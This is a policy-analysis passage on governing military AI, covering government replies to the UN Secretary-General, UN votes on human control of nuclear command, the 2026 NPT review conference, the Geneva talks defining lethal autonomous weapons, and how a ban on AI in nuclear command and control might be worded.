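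The Assembly did explain one term, saying that "responsible application" of military AI includes AI that is human-centric, accountable, safe, secure, trustworthy and used in compliance with international law. Several of these words are vague, as is "responsible" itself, which Iran and Russia later rejected altogether.

The resolution also excludes civilian AI. This is a problem for nuclear stability because a program that finds trucks in commercial satellite pictures is civilian until military targeting staff start using it. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, later warned that the line between civilian and military AI was blurring.

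### Twelve replies compared

Guterres published the replies in June 2025 in the United Nations report *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. It contains answers from 31 governments and the European Union. Seven of these governments have nuclear weapons: Britain, China, France, India, Pakistan, Russia and Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal. The report has no reply from the United States or North Korea. The table compares the seven with five governments without nuclear weapons.

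| Government | Names strategic stability? | Main effect of AI it describes | Defines either term? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | No | Less time to decide; misreading an adversary's intent | AI only |
| China | No | Miscalculation; arms race; pursuit of absolute superiority | No |
| France | No | Escalation and an arms race, if AI is "in the wrong hands" | No |
| India | No | Ethical, legal and security challenges, unspecified | No |
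| Israel | No | Potential risks, unspecified | No |
| Pakistan | Yes | False confidence in a strike on nuclear forces; faster escalation | No |
| Russia | No | Technical failure; unauthorised access; use by non-state groups | No, but sets conditions for defining AI weapons |
| Egypt | No | Lower threshold for force; arms races; more autonomous nuclear weapons | No |
| Germany | Yes | Nuclear escalation, if AI enters nuclear command | No |
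| Indonesia | No ("strategic balance") | Better sensing, including of submarines; miscalculation | No |
| South Korea | No | Miscalculation, but also better means of preventing it | No |
| Switzerland | Yes | Software mistakes routine troop movements for hostile ones | No |

The three governments that use the term "strategic stability" don't seem to mean the same thing by it. Germany uses it for the effects of AI in nuclear command and pairs it with nuclear escalation, which suggests the narrow sense. Pakistan also discusses attacks on second-strike forces, so it probably means the narrow sense too. Switzerland lists strategic stability among legal, humanitarian and ethical concerns. It comes closest to explaining the term in a principle, headed "Stability", that AI should not worsen international tensions or create new paths to escalation. Tensions can worsen without giving anyone a reason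 to strike first, so this principle is closer to Warner's broader levels.

Like China, Russia left out the term, even though the two countries have issued joint statements on it. Russia also did not mention nuclear weapons. It wants to discuss military AI mainly in the Geneva expert group on autonomous weapons, whose parent treaty covers conventional arms, and this may explain why it left nuclear weapons out.

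The Secretary-General's summary at the front of the report leaves out these differences. One sentence reads "Potential repercussions for strategic stability and escalation were noted", without naming any government. The summary also repeats China's warning against "absolute military advantage" without attributing it to China. UN reports normally summarize views this way, but it makes the term "strategic stability" look more settled than it is.

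### Is surveillance the danger or the remedy?

Egypt asked for less attention to intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance because it considered them less disruptive than command systems and target selection. Russia went further and listed prioritizing AI that gathers and processes information as one way to reduce the risks of AI weapons.

Indonesia wants the UN to discuss capabilities that directly affect "strategic balance", such as better satellite and anti-submarine sensing. Pakistan warned that AI-assisted surveillance could encourage a state to attack its rival's nuclear forces. Of the seven nuclear-armed states that replied, only Pakistan described this problem, although tracking software could also threaten Russian and Chinese mobile missiles.

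Egypt's ranking makes sense if the main worry is that a machine will kill the wrong people, since a surveillance program doesn't fire weapons. The ranking is backwards under the 1990 test, because an autonomous gun on a border may kill civilians without affecting any state's ability to retaliate, while a program that only sorts sonar recordings could help an attacker find missile submarines.

France's reply shows how ordinary such software can look. It describes Oreille d'or, an acoustic analysis system that helps operators focus on the signals that matter. The name means "golden ear", the French navy's nickname for its sonar analysts. France lists the system as a way to support its staff, next to software for training pilots, and doesn't mention submarines.

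South Korea thought software that interprets an opponent's behaviour could prevent miscalculation. Switzerland described a case in which such software mistakes routine troop movements for an attack and prompts its owner to strike first. Which outcome is likelier depends on how often the software is wrong and whether its users have time to check. Britain added that even a system that works well may struggle when the opponent also uses AI, because AI-driven operations can be hard to interpret from outside.

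### Attempts at a definition

Britain called AI "a family of general-purpose technologies" that may let machines do tasks that traditionally needed human or biological intelligence, especially when the machines learn from data. This definition is clear enough for a discussion but too broad to be much use in a treaty, since it might cover any radar that sorts aircraft from birds without a human operator.

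Russia said a definition of AI-based weapons and military equipment should describe the types of system and the key features of their use, allow for future systems, and make sense to engineers, soldiers, lawyers and ethicists. In Russia's view, the definition should not limit technological progress or define the systems "solely by describing their functions". Russia also opposed treating existing highly automated weapons as a special category that needs urgent restrictions.

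It would be hard to meet all these conditions at once. The condition about functions is the most troublesome for strategic stability, because tracking software matters for what it does. "Software that locates mobile missile launchers" describes the danger better than any account of how the program works, which may change within a year. Russia's use of "solely" still leaves room for a definition that combines function with something else.

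India took almost the opposite approach. It wanted any rules to focus on "applications and use" and leave the technology and its components alone. This position is close to the American roundtable's advice to specify the function, and it would allow a rule about tracking launchers. It would also protect India's access to chips and civilian software, which is probably its main purpose.

Iran objected to the term "responsible application", which it found too abstract and open to political misuse, and proposed "peaceful application" instead. But "peaceful" is no easier to apply to a weapon, and a government could call a satellite that watches a neighbour's missiles peaceful or threatening depending on who owns the satellite.

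### India and Pakistan

Pakistan's reply has the fullest account of AI and nuclear deterrence in the report. It describes three links between them:

- Deterrence relies on human rationality, perception and political judgement. AI in nuclear forces could reduce the part these play and make automatic or accidental escalation more likely.
- In a region with nuclear weapons, AI used only for conventional war can also be dangerous. Automated responses could make the size and length of a conflict hard to control, and worsen what Pakistan calls "conventional-nuclear entanglement", in which conventional and nuclear operations become difficult to separate.
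- AI-assisted intelligence can give "a false sense of confidence" to a state that is considering a pre-emptive strike on its rival's nuclear forces.

The point about false confidence is the most original. An attacker acts on what it believes, even if it overestimates its ability to track missiles. Most of the debate about tracking is instead about whether AI can really find hidden missiles, which sceptics have good reasons to doubt. In the earlier example of a country with 20 launchers, suppose its rival's software overstates the chance of destroying each one by four percentage points, giving 99 per cent when the true figure is 95. The rival would think it had an 82 per cent chance of destroying them all, when the real chance was 36 per cent.

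The defender can't see these estimates, so it might disperse its launchers early in a crisis or delegate authority to use them, even if the software is poor. Pakistan doesn't give an example of either.

Pakistan wants the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, to take up these risks, and proposed a new agenda item on them in 2023. Measures could include a commitment to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, a ban on using AI to manipulate data or target nuclear command systems, and restraints on AI capabilities that could start pre-emptive strikes. Pakistan also suggested that the UN might later keep a register of military uses of AI, based on voluntary reports from governments.

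The proposal to protect nuclear command systems is the most specific, but nobody could easily check compliance, since a state would keep any cyber operation against them secret. The proposed restraint on pre-emptive capabilities is much vaguer, because almost any good surveillance system could help with a pre-emptive strike and Pakistan does not explain where the limit would be. The Conference works by consensus, so India could block all of these proposals.

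India's reply concentrates on humanitarian law, which India thinks AI could help armies follow, and on developing countries' access to technology. It does not mention nuclear weapons, deterrence or escalation. India supports "human judgment and oversight" of military AI in general, and is preparing a framework for judging whether defence AI is trustworthy, based on reliability, safety, transparency, fairness and privacy. These principles would not rule out using AI to find Pakistani missiles, if the software was reliable and secure.

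India's nuclear policy is set out elsewhere, in the government's January 2003 statement on its doctrine. The statement commits India not to use nuclear weapons first, except in retaliation for a major biological or chemical attack. Only the civilian political leadership can authorise nuclear retaliation. This rule resembles the human control pledge, but it was written to settle which people decide, and it leaves open how far software may shape the information they receive.

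India and Pakistan both want people to keep a role in military decisions, and neither wants controls that would restrict peaceful uses of AI. They differ on humanitarian law, where Pakistan stresses judgements that machines can't easily make. They also differ on new rules. Pakistan favours a binding ban on autonomous weapons that operate without human control, while India speaks of appropriate regulation that respects national jurisdiction.

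India and Pakistan disagree mainly over whether military AI is a nuclear question. Their military positions probably explain much of this. India has larger conventional forces and also has to deter China, so it has little to gain from a UN negotiation about surveillance of Pakistan's arsenal. Pakistan, as the weaker side, would benefit most from limits on such surveillance. START followed a similar pattern, with each side finding the other's weapons destabilising. Pakistan's interest in such limits doesn't make its argument wrong, and India could use the same argument about Chinese tracking of Indian missiles.

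A UN body may not be the best place to settle this dispute. In the Lahore memorandum of 1999, India and Pakistan agreed to consult each other on security concepts and nuclear doctrines, which would cover a dispute of this kind. Neither country mentioned that agreement in its reply to the UN.

### The 2025 vote on nuclear command

In his 2025 report, Guterres urged all states with nuclear weapons to agree that humans, not machines, would make any decision to use them. His request was about as narrow as the promise Biden and Xi had made. That autumn, a group of countries led by Mexico asked for considerably more.

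The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) begins by reaffirming that only the total elimination of nuclear weapons can guarantee that nobody uses them. Its main demand is that until then "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology" (reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026).

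The demand covers whole systems, from warning sensors to the transmission of orders, so it applies to the information a leader receives as well as the decision. But it does not forbid AI in any of these systems, and its reference to systems that integrate AI implies that some will. Like the nuclear powers' own pledges, the paragraph does not explain what control or oversight would involve.

The General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations' account of the session, the nine opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) notes that all the nuclear weapon states opposed the resolution or abstained, so China, which is not among the nine, must have abstained.

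The American, British and French votes on the resolution need not mean that the three governments changed their view of human control, even though their joint pledge of 2022 covers much of the same ground. Either of two differences between the texts could have put them off. First, the governments wrote the pledge themselves and can each interpret it, and it refers to sovereign decisions, whereas the resolution makes a demand on behalf of states without nuclear weapons and ties it to disarmament. Second, the pledge covers "critical" actions, while the resolution would also cover routine communications.

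Some other votes don't reliably show what governments think about AI. Argentina voted against the resolution, although its reply to the Secretary-General had called for human control over critical decisions "at all times". Japan abstained, citing the balance between AI's opportunities and risks, according to *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems*, TRANSCEND Media Service's reprint of a report by the Japanese broadcaster NHK. Egypt, by contrast, thanked Mexico for its leadership, according to a United Nations transcript.

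*The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, describes the resolution as a cautious move towards reducing risk, limited by rivalry and by the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. That seems fair. Resolutions of this kind are not binding, so this one depends on persuading the states that have nuclear weapons, and none of the five recognised nuclear powers voted for it.

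A second resolution that autumn continued the wider discussion of military AI. It drew far more support, passing the Assembly's disarmament committee by 166 votes to 5, but the United States and Russia both opposed it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Guterres had recommended a dedicated UN process on the subject, but SIPRI reports that the Assembly agreed only to informal exchanges in 2026. Russia had argued against new forums in its reply.

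### The 2026 Non-Proliferation Treaty conference

The nuclear powers had another chance to accept a common text at the four-week Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference in spring 2026. According to Sethi and Samudra (2026), proposals for human control of nuclear command had unusually broad support at first.

The second revised draft of the final document called for "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control" over nuclear weapons and for steps to reduce the risks of AI. The third revision replaced both with a general reference to discussing the "risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies", according to Elbahtimy's *One Day To Go*. A government could satisfy that wording through discussion alone.

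InDepthNews (2026) reports that Russia alone had opposed the AI language in earlier drafts. If so, the United States, Britain and France were willing in May to accept a commitment close to the one they had voted against in December. This would support the view that they had objected more to the resolution's form and its sponsors' aims than to human control. Russia's position is harder to explain, because it told the conference in its report that human judgement plays a "decisive role" in nuclear matters. It may have preferred to describe its practice rather than accept an obligation that others could hold it to.

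Besides the AI wording, the drafters cut passages on North Korea's weapons, nuclear sharing and the safety of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine, as they tried to find a text that everyone could accept. The conference president produced four drafts and then decided not to put the text up for adoption, according to L'Orient Today's *Failure of UN talks on nuclear nonproliferation*. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* notes that this was the third review conference in a row to end without an agreed document.

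India and Pakistan have never joined the treaty, so even if the conference had agreed on a text, it could not have committed either country to human control, let alone to limits on the surveillance that Pakistan fears.

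## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have spent longer trying to define autonomous weapons than any other military use of AI. An autonomous weapon is roughly one that can select and attack targets without further human action, but diplomats have disagreed about the exact definition since they first met on the subject in Geneva in 2014. They agreed on a working description in September 2026, but two months later they failed to agree to negotiate a treaty.

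### The forum and its consensus rule

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular weapons through separate protocols and has 128 member states. Experts held three informal meetings from 2014 to 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The member states then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), and all of them can take part.

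The group must work and adopt its reports by consensus (United Nations, 2023), so any member can block a text. The advantage is that the United States, Russia and China all take part. Governments that wanted to ban landmines and cluster munitions eventually negotiated treaties elsewhere, and none of these three countries has joined either treaty.

In 2023 the members asked the group for elements of "an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be a treaty or something weaker. "Advocating for a Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons Systems", a paper in *Ethik und Militär* by supporters of a treaty, calls this mandate "weak and without ambition". The group held 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, introduced a draft known as the rolling text at the second session of 2024 and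 revised it until the group finished in September 2026.

### One weapon under four definitions

The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, shows how much the national definitions differ. A loitering munition is a flying bomb that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. The Harpy's operators can launch it without knowing where any target is. It searches for radar signals, compares them with a stored library of enemy air-defence radars, and dives on a radar that matches. If the radar stops transmitting, the Harpy breaks off the attack.

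In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Aurel Sari, a professor of international law, distinguishes what people do from what the weapon does. People decide that active enemy radars are lawful targets, build the library, and set the level of confidence required for a match. The weapon then finds and confirms the particular radar it will attack.

The Harpy is an autonomous weapon under directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy since 2012. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that American definitions depend mainly on the operator's role in choosing targets, not on the weapon's sophistication. A weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets" without further action by an operator. It is semi-autonomous if an operator has selected the targets or target groups, as when an officer fires a "fire and forget" missile at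 a known radar. An officer who launches a Harpy may have selected only an area and some types of radar.

China proposed a much narrower definition in 2018, with five characteristics:

- the weapon is lethal;
- it is fully autonomous, with no human intervention or control during the whole task;
- nobody can terminate it once it has started;
- its effect is indiscriminate, because it kills and injures regardless of conditions and targets;
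- it learns from its surroundings, and its abilities grow beyond what people expected.

A weapon must meet all five criteria to fall under China's definition. The Harpy doesn't meet the last two, because it attacks only radars that match its library and it doesn't learn. The definition therefore excluded a weapon that China owned, having bought Harpys from Israel in the 1990s. It is hard to think of any weapon that would meet all five criteria, or of a reason an army would want one.

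In 2019, Russia defined autonomous weapons as fully autonomous unmanned machines, other than munitions, that carry out combat or support missions without any operator involvement. The Harpy is a munition, so Russia's definition excludes it regardless of how the weapon chooses its targets. The American directive, by contrast, expressly covers guided munitions "capable of automated target selection" (annotated text in CNAS, 2023).

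States that want a treaty generally favour a broad definition. Human Rights Watch (2021), which campaigns alongside them, proposed that a treaty cover every weapon that selects and engages targets "on the basis of sensor inputs". This would include the Harpy, because its radar receiver is a sensor. It would also include ships' guns that automatically fire at incoming missiles, and few navies would give those guns up.

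| Definition | What decides the answer | Is the Harpy an autonomous weapon? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, directive 3000.09 | Whether an operator selected the target or target group | Yes |
| China, 2018 | Whether the weapon has all five characteristics | No |
| Russia, 2019 | Whether it is an unmanned machine other than a munition, with no operator involved | No |
| Human Rights Watch, 2021 | Whether it selects targets from sensor inputs | Yes |

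These answers differ partly because the definitions had different purposes. The American definition determines which weapons need special review inside the Pentagon, so calling the Harpy autonomous would not stop anyone from building it. China offered its criteria while supporting a ban on the use of fully autonomous weapons, and a ban on weapons that nobody has would not require it to give up anything. Russia opposed any new restrictions. Campaigners wanted binding limits, so they needed a definition that covered existing weapons.

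### Negotiating the working characterisation

The group called its definition a "characterisation", a softer word that leaves room for later changes. The table compares the December 2025 version, from the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), with the version the group adopted in September 2026, as quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

| Element | December 2025 | September 2026 |
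|---|---|---|
| Parts | A "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components | Weapons and technological components "operating together" |
| Functions | "can identify, select, and engage a target" | "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" |
| Lethality | Only in the name | "in a way that results in loss of life" |
| Human role | No intervention by a human operator "in the execution of these tasks" | No intervention "by a human being operating the system" |

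The group dropped "identify" from its definition of autonomous weapons in May 2025 and restored it that December. With the word included, a weapon counts as autonomous only if it identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention. An army might give a person a token part in one of these functions and argue that the weapon was no longer autonomous. Sari would define the weapons by selection and engagement alone, because people and machines share identification even in a weapon like the Harpy.

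Delegates argued longer about lethality. South Korea wanted the definition's main sentence to mention lethal force or causing death. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Panama objected that "lethal" has no basis in humanitarian law, which also protects people from injury and protects civilian property. In the compromise, the main sentence refers to loss of life, but a subparagraph keeps a weapon within the definition even if a particular use only injures people or damages objects.

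Some delegations also wanted to limit the definition to weapons designed for a certain purpose. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair recorded on the last evening that the group had rejected this and that "what matters is what a system is capable of doing". This is important for the Harpy, because its owner could say that it was designed to destroy equipment, even though it can also kill a radar's crew.

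The most difficult phrase was "specific group of targets". The definition excludes cases in which people have already chosen a specific target or group of targets. Bangladesh preferred "group of specific targets" because it feared that "specific group of targets" would let a machine choose individual targets within a broad category. Ireland, supporting a proposal from Brazil, was worried about the delay between choosing a target and attacking it. For example, an officer might choose a convoy of five radar trucks and launch a munition that flies for six hours before attacking. By then a different convoy may be in the same place, so the officer's choice would have little bearing on what the munition hits.

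The group kept the phrase "specific group", and the chair recorded that it means a group of targets that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they specify only a class of targets and the weapon chooses within it, the weapon counts as autonomous. A Harpy launched against any enemy radar in a valley therefore counts as autonomous. It is less clear whether a Harpy launched at three radars already located does, because people have chosen the targets but the weapon can still find its own.

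A legal reason for drawing the line at the choice of the specific target is that an attacker must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Sari points out that someone can know rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether the vehicle a sensor has found is a launcher or an ice-cream van. People can complete the check in advance if they have chosen a specific target. A Harpy is launched without one, so the machine must do part of the checking. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that people must make the legal judgement before they activate the weapon, and therefore wants strict limits on where, when and against what they may use it.

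The change from "functionally integrated" to "operating together" may matter most for strategic stability. Sari gives the example of a military weather station that supplies data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station is not functionally integrated with it, but the two operate together. The chair said the new phrase meant the same as the old one and avoided terms that delegations understood differently. Sari doubts that the meaning is the same, and thinks sensors and analysis software in a loose network might now count as parts of an autonomous weapon.

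Suppose an AI program finds a missile truck in satellite images and sends the truck's position to a missile, which launches without anyone's approval. On Sari's broad reading, the tracking program is part of an autonomous weapon. If an officer approves the launch, no part of the system counts as an autonomous weapon, although the program may threaten the other side's ability to retaliate just as much. SIPRI noted that an earlier version of the characterisation did not cover AI systems that only support human targeting decisions, and the final wording still requires that no human operator intervene.

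### Defining the function instead of the technique

The characterisation does not mention AI, so the group did not need to settle what AI is. Nigeria praised the wording as technologically neutral. A definition based on machine learning would probably have missed the Harpy, which compares signals with a library, and invited arguments about whether a particular program learns. It might also have gone out of date within a few years. Under a functional definition, people can usually tell whether a weapon is covered if they know what it can do and who chose its target.

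Russia opposed purely functional definitions in its 2025 reply to the UN, but in September 2026 it joined the consensus. The definition's reference to weapons and components may have helped, because it means the definition isn't purely functional.

However, a functional definition is as hard for inspectors to verify as the human control pledge, because a drone that needs an officer's approval to attack may look identical to one that doesn't. Governments could still use the definition in a rule for their own weapons.

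### What the group agreed in September 2026

The group also agreed on rules to go with the definition, and these are much more specific than the nuclear powers' promises of human control. The December 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed ways to achieve it, including limits on the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon could make by itself. The draft also required that the weapon could be deactivated in time or had a mechanism that would disable or destroy it.

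The prohibitions were weaker because most restated existing humanitarian law. The ICRC, in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), called the July draft a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations. But it regretted that the draft did not ban autonomous weapons that target people and had dropped a provision limiting autonomous attacks to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and military radars.

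The ICRC wanted these measures to protect civilians, and they would do little to protect nuclear stability. Its rule would permit attacks on objects that are military by nature, including the radars that the Harpy attacks. Radars that warn of a nuclear attack are also military by nature, and destroying one might convince a government that a nuclear strike was coming. The same is true of missiles, so a weapon that hunted nuclear missile trucks in an empty forest might meet all of the ICRC's limits while giving the government that owned them a strong reason to launch early.

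To reach consensus, the chair cut the text further in the last week, removing a paragraph on manufacturing and transferring weapons that armies could not use lawfully. Some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, and the chair thought "should" might weaken existing obligations, according to a United Nations transcript. Austria later complained that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute, as the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records.

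The group formally adopted its report on Friday, 4 September. The chair had proposed stopping the clock that evening, and an AFP report published by Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), dates the agreement to Saturday. By then more than 70 states supported using the group's work as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year earlier, 42 states had signed a joint statement supporting this.

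### The November review conference

The Convention's review conference in November had to decide what to do with the report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the call for a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covered these weapons, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

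Because the conference decides by consensus, their opposition blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The conference instead gave the group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to write an international instrument. Governments will decide only after the drafting whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, defended the result as a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate negotiating mandate.

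Thöni has a point, because a task to "elaborate an instrument" goes further than one to formulate elements of it. But the main question from 2023, whether the result would bind anyone, is still open.

### Why twelve years produced no treaty

One explanation is that governments could not limit these weapons without first agreeing on a definition. Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, named the definition as a key area of disagreement and thought the group might well fail to reach consensus. Bangladesh and Ireland objected to the phrase "specific group of targets" even though both wanted stronger rules, so they were raising a real difficulty with the definition rather than trying to avoid a treaty.

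The other explanation, which the events of 2026 support, is that some states did not want the limits under any definition. Within a year of Liu's article, the group had a definition that every member could accept, but the treaty mandate still failed two months later. Russia welcomed the report in September but said that its position was unchanged and that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war and that each state should decide for itself how to exercise human control.

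Turkey was even clearer. On the last evening of the September session, its delegate began by saying that the statement would not be about the definition. The delegate then said that Turkey was ready to join the consensus, but that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. The American position also counts against the first explanation. The United States has had its own workable definition since 2012, and it still prefers voluntary norms. That definition classifies the Harpy the same way as the campaigners' proposal does.

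The September agreement is an imperfect test of whether governments can agree on terms. They accepted the definition partly because it had no legal consequences. France and Portugal reminded the group that it was not negotiating a treaty, and Portugal said this gave delegations more flexibility. If the definition had determined which weapons a state must give up, the argument over "operating together" would probably have been much harder to settle.

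The main obstacle therefore seems to be that governments were unwilling to agree, though they often expressed this as a dispute over definitions. China's five criteria let it support a ban without giving anything up, and Russia's definition excluded munitions, a class of weapons that it makes itself. Better drafting could not have settled these differences, because the governments disagreed about which weapons they wanted to keep.

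Bangladesh told the group that arms control is "rarely an act of goodwill" and that states limit weapons when the limits make them safer than the weapons do. It argued that early negotiations would strengthen strategic stability, which the draft rules barely address. The United States and Russia were not persuaded in November. When the group begins to attach firmer rules to its definition in 2027, governments that accepted the wording as a harmless description may want to renegotiate it.

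## Banning AI from nuclear command: what would the ban cover?

A treaty banning AI from nuclear command and control could be one sentence long: "No party shall use artificial intelligence in its nuclear command and control." This would go further than the human control pledge, which in its narrowest form covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But two governments could sign the treaty and interpret it differently, because neither "artificial intelligence" nor "nuclear command and control" has an agreed definition.

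Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, made a narrower proposal for the P5, calling for a quick moratorium on putting "high-risk" AI models into nuclear command. The main worry was large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to generate text. Nobody can reliably trace how such a model reaches an answer, and its false answers are sometimes worded as if they were certain. Saltini also found "general confusion" among policy experts about what AI is.

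### Which software counts as AI?

Broad definitions of AI usually compare machines with people, as Britain's did in its reply to the UN. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut et al., 2023), a study for the US State Department, uses the Encyclopaedia Britannica's definition of AI as the ability of a computer or robot to do tasks "commonly associated with intelligent beings". By this definition the United States has used AI in nuclear operations since the late 1950s, when a computer network called SAGE began combining radar tracks of approaching bombers and assigning fighters to intercept them.

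Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, defines AI as machines doing tasks that people "used to believe required human intelligence", but warns that what counts as AI changes over time. People once thought a computer would need intelligence to win at chess, but when one won, they called it programming. If a treaty relied on the ordinary meaning of "AI", it would cover less software as people got used to the technology.

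Experts disagree about whether nuclear command systems contain AI. Saltini counts software that follows written rules as AI, and so concludes that AI has been part of these systems since the Cold War. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) found no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into them. Jack Shanahan is a retired general who ran the Pentagon's joint AI centre, so he presumably knew about the older software and didn't count it as AI. The one-sentence treaty would make governments remove programs they have relied on for decades if it used "AI" in Saltini's sense, but would have required no one to remove anything in 2025 if it used Shanahan's.

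Governments can avoid the question of what a ban would cover by not mentioning AI. Shanahan points out that the 2022 promise by the United States, Britain and France refers only to human control and involvement, regardless of the technology used. The first draft of the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, a set of voluntary American-led principles from 2023, repeated that promise. The final version, which Horowitz says 60 countries have endorsed, does not mention nuclear weapons.

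### Three definitions and five systems

A treaty could identify the software it bans by technique, by function, or by the role left to people. The clauses might read:

- By technique: no party shall use software that has learned its behaviour from data in nuclear command.
- By function: no party shall use software to assess a nuclear attack, prepare options for using nuclear weapons or send orders to use them.
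- By human role: no party shall act on the output of software in nuclear command unless a person has checked it.

Five systems, one old and four that are plausible today, show how differently these clauses work.

In 1983 the Soviet warning system Oko reported an incoming American attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, judged the warning false and reported a malfunction. This is the best-known case of a computer error that could have started a nuclear war, yet the technique clause would permit Oko because it did not use machine learning. The function clause would ban it. The human role clause would permit it, because Petrov did what the clause requires.

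A modern replacement might use a neural network to sort satellite signals into missile launches and harmless events. A neural network is software that adjusts its internal settings until it gives the right answers on a set of examples. Horowitz notes that this one would have to train on simulated attacks, because there is no large collection of real ones. The technique and function clauses would both ban it. Whether the human role clause would ban it depends largely on what the analyst sees. If the network passes on only the signals it classifies as launches, the analyst can catch its false alarms but not the launches it has missed.

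Suppose next that a commander's staff ask a language model to summarise 40 pages of military options in one page. The model might leave out the option of waiting for more information. An officer can check the summary only by reading the 40 pages, which is the work the model was meant to save. The technique clause would ban this use. The function clause probably would too, though a government could argue that summarising options is different from preparing them.

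Maintenance software predicts when a missile part will fail so that technicians can replace it first. McDonnell and colleagues expect this to make weapons more reliable and keep more of them available. The technique clause would ban the software if maintenance counts as part of nuclear command. The function clause would allow it, and the human role clause would too, as long as a technician decides what to replace.

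The last system is a conventional intelligence network that combines satellite images, drone video and intercepted signals to track mobile missile launchers. It may contain more advanced AI than the other four, but it isn't part of nuclear command and its users may have no nuclear weapons.

| System | Banned by technique? | Banned by function? | Banned by human role? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based warning software, 1980s | No | Yes | No, if an officer checks the alarm |
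| Neural network sorting satellite warnings | Yes | Yes | Partly, if nobody sees the signals it rejects |
| Language model summarising options | Yes | Probably | Yes, unless someone reads the originals |
| Software predicting missile maintenance | Yes, if maintenance is part of nuclear command | No | No, if a technician decides |
| Conventional network tracking launchers | No | No | No |

None of the clauses works well alone. The technique clause would ban maintenance software but permit Oko. The function clause is so broad that no nuclear power could comply, since all of them process warning data by computer. The human role clause needs no definition of AI, but a government could satisfy it by having an officer approve every output in two seconds.

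A ban defined by both technique and function would work better than one defined by either alone. A treaty that banned learned software from assessing attacks, preparing nuclear options and sending launch orders would cover neural networks and language models used for those tasks, but not older rule-based software or maintenance programs. However, it would also ban a neural network that recognised false alarms better than the rules it replaced. A government could also use machine learning to discover good rules, install only the rules, and claim to have complied.

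Saltini's proposal deals with some of this by assessing each model, its purpose and how much supervision it has. A program that chooses routes for messages would count as less risky than one that advises on strategy. This is a more sensible way to decide what to ban, but rivals would have to agree on each program's rating, and they keep their programs secret.

### The danger outside the ban

The tracking network may matter more for second-strike capability than the other four systems. Shanahan considers the widespread use of AI to find and follow other states' nuclear forces "especially destabilizing".

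A rival could use such a network without involving its own nuclear forces. McDonnell and colleagues point out that with better tracking and guidance, conventional missiles might destroy missile trucks without the barrage of nuclear warheads an attacker would otherwise need. Leaders losing their trucks this way might decide to use nuclear weapons, even though the attacker had used none and both sides had kept AI out of nuclear command.

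Horowitz finds it unclear whether AI tracking would threaten a second strike. An attacker would have to find all the launchers at once across a large country, pass their positions to its weapons, and hit them before they moved. If a launcher truck travels at 60 kilometres an hour and a missile arrives 15 minutes after the last sighting, the truck could be anywhere within 15 kilometres of where it was seen, an area of about 700 square kilometres. If the delay falls to five minutes, the area shrinks to about 80 square kilometres. Real trucks mostly keep to roads, so the areas to search would be smaller. AI can shorten the time it takes to recognise a truck and choose a weapon, but not the missile's flight time, which matters less if the missile can receive new positions on the way.

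Even so, leaving tracking out could weaken the rest of the agreement, because a government that doubts it could retaliate has more reason to break the ban. Horowitz suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan may be more tempted by automation than other governments.

The ban might also leave Moscow dissatisfied. In December 2021 General Valery Gerasimov, head of Russia's General Staff, said talks on strategic stability should cover AI along with space and cyberspace. McDonnell and colleagues think Russia's concerns included American sensors in space that could track its mobile missiles.

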